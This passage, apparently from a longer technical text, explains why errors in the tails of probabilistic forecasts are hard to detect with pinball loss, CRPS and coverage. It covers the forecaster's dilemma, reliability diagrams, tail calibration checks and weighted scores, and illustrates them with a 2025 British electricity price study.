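An average over time can hide errors that cancel. A forecaster who halves the true spread on 28% of days and doubles it on the other 72% has average realised and implied losses that are about equal at the 95th percentile. Knüppel and colleagues mention a variant that can catch this kind of error, in which the evaluator regresses realised scores on implied ones and tests for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. This test doesn't work when the implied score hardly changes from one occasion to the next.

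The result also depends on the score. In an example from Knüppel and colleagues, the outcome is normally distributed and the forecaster issues a t-distribution with the correct mean and variance but heavier tails. The forecaster is overconfident under the logarithmic score, but a score that uses only the mean and variance shows no error. They recommend the entropy test when the result has to be easy to interpret. When the aim is to detect as many errors as possible, they recommend a different test, based on a histogram of where each realised score falls among the scores the forecast implied.

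A forecast can pass all of these tests and still be of little use. The climatological forecaster from the utility example ignores the weather, but has a realised profile that is symmetric and equal to the implied one.

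## How well the scores detect errors in the tails

The comparisons so far mostly used expected losses, which nobody observes. In a real record, an evaluator can detect an error only if it raises the average loss by more than chance would. Errors in the tails are hard to detect because a misplaced tail percentile adds little to the loss and the outcomes that would reveal the error are rare.

### Tail errors add little to the loss

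Suppose the outcome is standard normal. A forecast median that is half a standard deviation too high or too low adds 0.049 to the expected pinball loss. The same error at the 99th percentile adds only 0.002 if the forecast is too far out, and 0.005 if it is too near the centre. The added loss is roughly proportional to the density of outcomes around the quantile, and few outcomes fall near the 99th percentile. But the forecast that is too near the centre is seriously wrong, since 3.4% of outcomes exceed it instead of 1%.

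An increase of 0.005 is noticeable at the 99th percentile, where the correct forecast's loss is only 0.027, but it barely changes the average over all percentiles. Suppose a forecaster gets every percentile up to the 94th right and then repeats the 94th percentile for the 95th to the 99th. This forecast has no upper tail, and 6% of outcomes exceed its "99th percentile", but its average loss over the 99 percentiles is only 0.1% higher than the correct forecast's.

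### Tail losses are noisy

A year of daily data should contain only three or four outcomes beyond the 99th percentile. On the other 361 days or so, the loss at that percentile is small and varies little, so those few outcomes produce nearly all the variation in the yearly average. For a perfect forecast of a standard normal outcome, the standard error of that average is 0.0023. Placing the percentile half a standard deviation too far out raises the expected loss by about the same amount.

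Comparing two forecasters on the same days removes some of this noise. The table compares a correct forecaster with one who misplaces a percentile by half a standard deviation, over 365 independent days.

| Misplaced percentile | Expected difference in loss | Standard error of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.049 | 0.012 | 4.1 |
| 99th, too near the centre | 0.0050 | 0.0033 | 1.5 |
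| 99th, too far out | 0.0023 | 0.0017 | 1.4 |

One year of data is enough to identify the worse median forecast almost every time, but an evaluator would need seven to nine years of data to identify the worse 99th percentile forecast as reliably.

In *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, Browell and Fasiolo (2021) forecast net load, which is electricity consumption minus the output of small local generators, for 14 regions of Great Britain. They note that the average pinball loss gives more weight to percentiles near the median than to those in the tails, and that the losses at single tail percentiles vary too much to tell forecasting systems apart. They therefore used pinball loss only for the 10th to 90th percentiles and judged the tails by calibration and interval width.

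A grid operator may need forecasts of percentiles far more extreme than the 1st or 99th. In an example from Browell and Fasiolo, the operator holds enough reserve for all but about four hours a year, which requires a forecast of the 0.05th percentile. The usual pinball profile covers only the 1st to 99th percentiles, so two forecasts that agree on those 99 percentiles have identical profiles, even if they differ further into the tails.

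### What no proper score can detect

A longer record reduces the noise, but it doesn't help detect errors at the far end of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

Their proof mixes two distributions. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ one with a heavier tail, and suppose the forecaster reports the mixture $M=(1-\lambda)G+\lambda F$ for some small $\lambda$. Write $\bar S(P,Q)$ for the expected penalty of forecast $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$. If outcomes followed $M$, then $M$ would be the best forecast, so

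$$(1-\lambda)\bar S(M,G)+\lambda\bar S(M,F)\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\bar S(G,G)+\lambda\bar S(G,F).$$

The left side is the expected penalty of $M$ under the mixture, and the right side is that of $G$. Propriety also means that $\bar S(M,F)$ is at least $\bar S(F,F)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$\bar S(M,G)-\bar S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\bigl(\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\bigr).$$

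The right side goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. But however small $\lambda$ is, the tail of $M$ is eventually much heavier than the tail of $G$, because far enough out almost all of $M$'s probability comes from $F$.

For example, suppose the outcome is standard normal, but the forecast is a mixture of 99% standard normal and 1% t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The forecast puts the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean at 1 in 5,300, when the true chance is 1 in 3.5 million. Yet the expected CRPS rises by only about 0.000002 from 0.564. The increase is the same if the two distributions are swapped, so a forecaster who reports a plain normal distribution when the outcome has the heavy-tailed one is penalized just as little.

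Brehmer and Strokorb also show that some summaries of a tail, such as the largest possible value, have no proper score. If $G$ never exceeds 10 and $F$ can reach 20, any mixture that gives $F$ some weight, however small, can also reach 20. The correct report therefore jumps from 10 to 20 as soon as $F$ has any weight, while expected scores change only gradually. The same problem ruled out a proper score for the shortest interval.

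Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores doesn't get around the result. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the limitations of judging machine-learning forecasts by proper scores, along with the large samples that rare events require.

The theorem doesn't apply to the 95th or 99th percentile, which have proper scores. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need a high percentile like these rather than the tail's behaviour in the limit. The main obstacle to detecting errors at these percentiles is noise, which more data reduces.

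### British electricity prices in 2025

In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) give a real example of how little the usual scores can show about a tail. They forecast the price of electricity in Britain's day-ahead auction for all 8,759 hours of 2025, using eleven percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. Half of all prices that year were between £70 and £96 per megawatt-hour (MWh), but the price exceeded £200 in 52 hours and once reached £620.

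Three of their models are especially useful to compare. The first is a neural network that processes each day as a sequence of hours. The second is a quantile regression forest, a large set of decision trees that takes its percentiles from past prices in similar conditions. The third is a standard autoregressive benchmark, which relies heavily on earlier prices. Losses and scores in the table are in pounds per MWh, and coverage is for the 90% interval.

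| Model | Pinball loss, 5th | Pinball loss, 95th | 90% Winkler score | CRPS | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.17 | 1.39 | 51.2 | 5.59 | 89.5% | 12% |
| Quantile forest | 1.17 | 1.22 | 47.8 | 5.85 | 91.7% | 71% |
| Autoregressive benchmark | 1.86 | 1.70 | 71.2 | 6.52 | 89.3% | 6% |

Each Winkler score is 20 times the sum of the two pinball losses. For the neural network, 20 × (1.17 + 1.39) = 51.2.

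The neural network has the better CRPS, though the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and the forest has the better Winkler score. Neither score shows how differently the two models behaved when prices spiked. The network's intervals contained the price in 6 of the 52 hours above £200, and the forest's did in 37.

The CRPS doesn't show this because it gives the 95th percentile little weight. Agrawal and O'Sullivan approximate the CRPS from the eleven percentiles, with a weight of 0.05 on the loss at the 95th percentile and 0.2 on the loss at the median. The forest's advantage of 0.17 at the 95th percentile therefore lowers its CRPS by less than 0.01. The network's lower losses from the 10th to the 80th percentile easily outweigh that.

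The pinball loss at the 95th percentile also dilutes the effect of the spikes, because it averages over the whole year. Moving the forecast £30 closer to the price in each of the 52 hours would lower the yearly average by only 0.17, which equals the gap between the two models.

The symmetry of the profiles is an even poorer guide to errors in the tails. The network's losses at mirror-image percentiles differ by at most 0.22, or 6% of the height of its profile, so many readers would call it symmetric. The benchmark missed 49 of the 52 hours above £200, but its losses are visibly higher *below* the median, so a reader who used the profile to find the faulty tail would look at low prices. It did have trouble there too, covering only 48% of the hours with negative prices. The forest has both the most symmetric profile and the best coverage of spikes, so choosing the model with the most symmetric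 profile would have worked here.

The Winkler score and the pinball loss at the 95th percentile both rank the forest ahead of the network and the network ahead of the benchmark, the same order as coverage above £200, but they don't show how much the models differ in those hours. Agrawal and O'Sullivan's conclusion that aggregate scores were uninformative about reliability in the tails is therefore too strong for these two scores, though it is fair for the CRPS and overall coverage.

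### Recalibration and combination

Agrawal and O'Sullivan then tried two ways of improving the neural network's intervals. One was conformal recalibration, which uses the errors of earlier forecasts to work out how far to move each end of the interval. They tested a fixed correction, based on the second half of 2024, and a rolling one, updated daily from the latest 60 days of available data.

The other was to combine models by quantile regression averaging, the weighting method introduced earlier, with separate weights at each percentile.

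| Method | Average width | Coverage, all hours | 90% Winkler score | Coverage, above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | £32.5 | 89.5% | 51.2 | 12% |
| Fixed recalibration | £34.3 | 91.2% | 51.3 | 12% |
| Rolling recalibration | £34.1 | 90.0% | 51.7 | 19% |
| Network and forest | £32.8 | 89.3% | 44.1 | 65% |
| Network, forest and benchmark | £32.8 | 90.0% | 44.1 | 65% |

Rolling recalibration brought overall coverage to exactly 90%, but the Winkler score became slightly worse. The correction at each end of the interval is the same for every hour of the day, so it can't widen the interval only when a spike is likely. Recalibration was more useful for the network's 80% intervals, raising their coverage from 77.8% to 80.1%.

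Combining the network with the forest raised coverage above £200 to 65% with almost no change in average width. The forest generally had the larger weight in both tails, and the network had the larger weight in the centre. These weights match the models' losses in the centre and the upper tail, but in the lower tail the forest's losses were no lower than the network's. Adding the benchmark lowered the CRPS from 5.23 to 5.14 but made no difference to the forecasts of spikes.

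### The forecaster's dilemma

Even a perfect forecast's 90% intervals would contain the price in fewer than 90% of hours selected because their prices turned out to be high, so 90% is not the right benchmark for the 12% and 71%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains this effect.

In their simulation, the outcome is the sum of two normally distributed parts, each with mean zero. A good forecaster knows the first part in advance, which has a variance of one third, but can't predict the second, which has a variance of two thirds. The perfect forecaster reports the correct distribution each time. An "extremist" adds 2.5 to every forecast, which makes nearly all of them far too high. The table compares the two on all outcomes and on the highest 5%. The CRPS values come from 10,000 simulated outcomes, and the coverage of the 90% intervals follows from the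 normal distribution.

| Forecaster | Coverage, all outcomes | Coverage, highest 5% | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90% | 48% | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Extremist | 8% | 65% | 2.05 | 0.79 |

On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does best on both measures. Very high outcomes occur mostly when the unpredictable part is high, which no forecaster could have known. If people judge forecasters only after extreme events, the best strategy is to always predict extremes.

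Tichy (2023), who works for a company that makes forecasting software for retailers, gives a simpler case in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. If we look only at the grocery items that a shop sold none of on a given day, every forecast was too high, because each was above zero. This would be true even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

Evaluating a forecast only on outcomes above a threshold has the same effect as multiplying a proper score by 1 when the outcome is above the threshold and by 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011 that this makes the score improper. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution with everything below the threshold removed.

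Lerch and colleagues scored four models' forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, the models scored better for the current quarter than for four quarters ahead, as expected. When they kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to do better four quarters ahead.

The remedy is to select cases by something known beforehand, such as the forecast itself. For British prices, this could be the residual load, which is forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar output. In 2023 and 2024, prices exceeded £150 in 40% of the hours when residual load was at least 30 gigawatts. An evaluator can identify such hours the day before, and a forecast that uses this information correctly should cover the price in about 90% of them.

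### What coverage during price spikes can still show

Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite the forecaster's dilemma, and they fixed their £200 threshold before looking at the test year so that they couldn't choose one that suited a particular model. But the hours above it are still selected by outcome, so coverage of 71% isn't evidence that the forest's intervals were too narrow, and 12% alone doesn't prove that the network was miscalibrated.

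The figures are more useful for comparing models, provided that the better one didn't succeed just by always forecasting high prices. The forest didn't do this, since its overall coverage was close to 90% and it had the lower pinball loss at the 95th percentile. Its intervals were 13% wider than the network's, which could explain a little of its advantage. The combined forecast removes most of this doubt, because its intervals were only 1% wider than the network's and still covered 65% of the spikes. All the models had the same information cut-off, so much of the network's shortfall was avoidable.

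With only 52 hours, the exact percentages are uncertain, and Agrawal and O'Sullivan give no confidence intervals. High prices also come in runs, so the hours are not independent. But even if the 52 hours amounted to only 13 independent events, the gap between 12% and 71% would be nearly four standard errors.

The ranking depends on which extreme one looks at. In the 149 hours with negative prices, the network covered 87% and the forest 70%. All these results come from one market in one year.

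### Miss rates at each end

The most direct check of a tail percentile is to count how many outcomes fell beyond it. If the correct miss rate is $p$ and the record has $n$ independent outcomes, the standard error of the observed rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Over 365 days, this is 1.1 percentage points for the 5th or 95th percentile and 0.5 points for the 1st or 99th.

Counting misses, meaning outcomes beyond the forecast percentile, is often a more sensitive test than the pinball loss. If the forecast 99th percentile is half a standard deviation too near the centre, the expected number of misses in a year rises from 3.7 to about 12. The chance of eight or more misses in a year is then 93%, compared with 3% for a correct forecast, whereas the difference in pinball loss was only 1.5 standard errors. A percentile that is too far out is harder to detect, because the evaluator has to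 notice an absence of misses. When it is too far out by the same amount, 42% of years have no misses, compared with 3% for a correct forecast.

Miss rates show the direction of the error in each tail, which the loss profile may not. They reveal forecasts that are too narrow or too wide, and pairs of opposite errors that happen to have the same loss. But a large miss counts the same as a small one.

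Miss rates can also look fine when a forecast fails at particular times. In the British study, 5.8% of prices fell below the neural network's interval and 4.7% fell above it, when each figure should have been 5%. If all 8,759 hours were independent, 5.8% would be 3.4 standard errors from the correct rate. But errors in neighbouring hours tend to be alike, and if each day counted as a single observation, the difference would be less than one standard error. The share of prices above the interval was slightly under 5%, even though the network missed 46 of the 52 largest spikes.

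### Quantile reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the stated level $\tau$ of every percentile against the share of outcomes that fell at or below the forecast quantile, so a calibrated forecast lies on the diagonal. The curve can show whether a problem affects only one tail or the whole distribution.

Small errors near the corners of the plot are hard to see. At the 99th percentile, a miss rate of 3% instead of 1% moves the point by only 2% of its height. Browell and Fasiolo therefore also used worm plots, which magnify departures in the tails, and added bands showing how much variation to expect from a calibrated forecast. The bands account for the similarity between neighbouring half-hours.

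These plots showed that when Browell and Fasiolo used quantile regression for the extreme percentiles, the forecasts were miscalibrated below the 1st and above the 99th percentile in all 14 regions. Pinball losses from the 10th to the 90th percentile could not reveal this failure. Replacing the tails with a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values beyond a high threshold, made the forecasts consistent with calibration. The quantile regression tails had produced the narrowest intervals, so an evaluator who compared only sharpness would have chosen the miscalibrated method.

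The standard diagram averages over all occasions, so it can hide errors that cancel. Allen, Koh and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster from the same simulation as the ideal and climatological forecasters. Each day this forecaster reports an equal mixture of the true normal distribution and a copy shifted by one standard deviation, up or down at random. Only 1.0% of outcomes exceed the forecast 95th percentile on days with an upward shift, and 9.0% do on the other days. The average is exactly 5%, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other percentile.

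Gneiting and Resin use a different reliability diagram that can detect this. For a single level, such as the 95th percentile, it plots each forecast value against the 95th percentile of the outcomes that followed forecasts of that value. The unfocused forecaster's curve departs from the diagonal because unusually high forecasts tend to come from the days with an upward shift. For example, the diagram would show whether a price forecast's 95th percentile is about right at £100 but too low at £250.

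A forecaster may give the same forecast for hours with spikes as for thousands of ordinary hours. The forecast percentile may then be correct for the group as a whole, even though the forecaster gave no sign of expecting the spikes. Such a forecaster is calibrated but lacks information, and only a comparison with a better-informed forecaster would show this.

### Histograms of the probability integral transform

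The probability integral transform, the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome landed, contains the same information as the standard reliability diagram, but a histogram of it makes errors in the forecast's shape easier to recognise. A calibrated forecast would have a flat histogram. In the earlier example of a normal forecast for an outcome with a Laplace distribution, the pinball profile was symmetric, but the histogram would have a clear peak in the middle.

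Wide bins can hide errors in the tails. With 20 bins, the last one covers everything above the 95th percentile. In the Laplace example it would contain 4.9% of outcomes, close to the correct 5%, even though 1.9% of outcomes exceed the 99th percentile instead of 1%. With 100 bins, outcomes above the 99th percentile would have their own bin, but a year of daily data would average fewer than four outcomes per bin.

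Allen, Koh and colleagues propose a version for the tail alone. It checks how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ and by how much they exceed it. For the frequency, one compares the share of outcomes above $t$ with the average probability that the forecasts gave to exceeding it. For the size of the excess, one takes only the outcomes above $t$ and calculates

$$Z=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

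If the tail is right, the values of $Z$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the cold evening described earlier, the forecast gave a 3.6% chance of demand above 1,150 MW. If demand had reached 1,180 MW, $Z$ would have been 0.77, because 77% of the forecast's probability above 1,150 MW was between 1,150 and 1,180 MW.

This check selects cases by outcome but avoids the forecaster's dilemma. It compares each high outcome with the forecast distribution conditional on demand exceeding the threshold, so a perfect forecaster passes.

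Both parts are necessary. Allen, Koh and colleagues give an example in which outcomes are exponentially distributed and their expected size changes from day to day. The forecaster varies the expected size by the right amount, but on the wrong days. The average forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is then correct, but the largest outcomes come mostly on days when the true expected size is large and the forecaster has reported a smaller one, so the excesses over the threshold are larger than forecast.

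*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that a forecast can pass the standard calibration checks and still be miscalibrated in the tail, or fail them and still be calibrated there. It proposes adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss.

### Scores weighted towards one tail

An evaluator who wants to rank forecasters by their upper tails needs a score. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds a weight $w$ to the usual formula:

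$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

Setting $w$ to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it makes the score depend only on the forecast probabilities of exceeding values above that threshold. The score stays proper because the weight applies to possible values $z$, not to the outcome, so every occasion still counts. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of all outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist scored 0.575.

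The pinball profile can't be focused on a fixed price. A forecast 95th percentile might be £110 in one hour and £300 in the next, so its average loss mixes ordinary prices with spikes. A trader who loses money whenever the price exceeds £200 could instead use a threshold-weighted score with the threshold set at £200.

In the same simulation, the score barely penalised a forecaster who ignored all current information and always reported the long-run distribution. That forecaster scored 0.019, almost as well as the perfect one. If the threshold is so high that no outcome in the record exceeds it, the forecast with the least probability above it always gets the best score, even if the true distribution has a heavy tail. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared two forecasts whose tails were both too light. As they raised the threshold,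 significance tests based on the weighted score increasingly favoured the forecast with the lighter tail, which was further from the truth.

Weighted scores were not found to be consistently better than ordinary ones at telling forecasters apart. Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem also applies to weighted scores.

One can also average the pinball losses with larger weights in the upper tail. Moderate weights may change little, because losses near the centre are much larger. If each loss in the British study's CRPS is multiplied by $\tau^2$, a factor 3.6 times as large at the 95th percentile as at the median, the neural network still scores better than the forest, at 1.71 to 1.76. The forest scores better only when the weights concentrate on the highest percentiles. Averaging just the 90th and 95th percentile losses gives 1.59 for the forest and 1.72 for the network.
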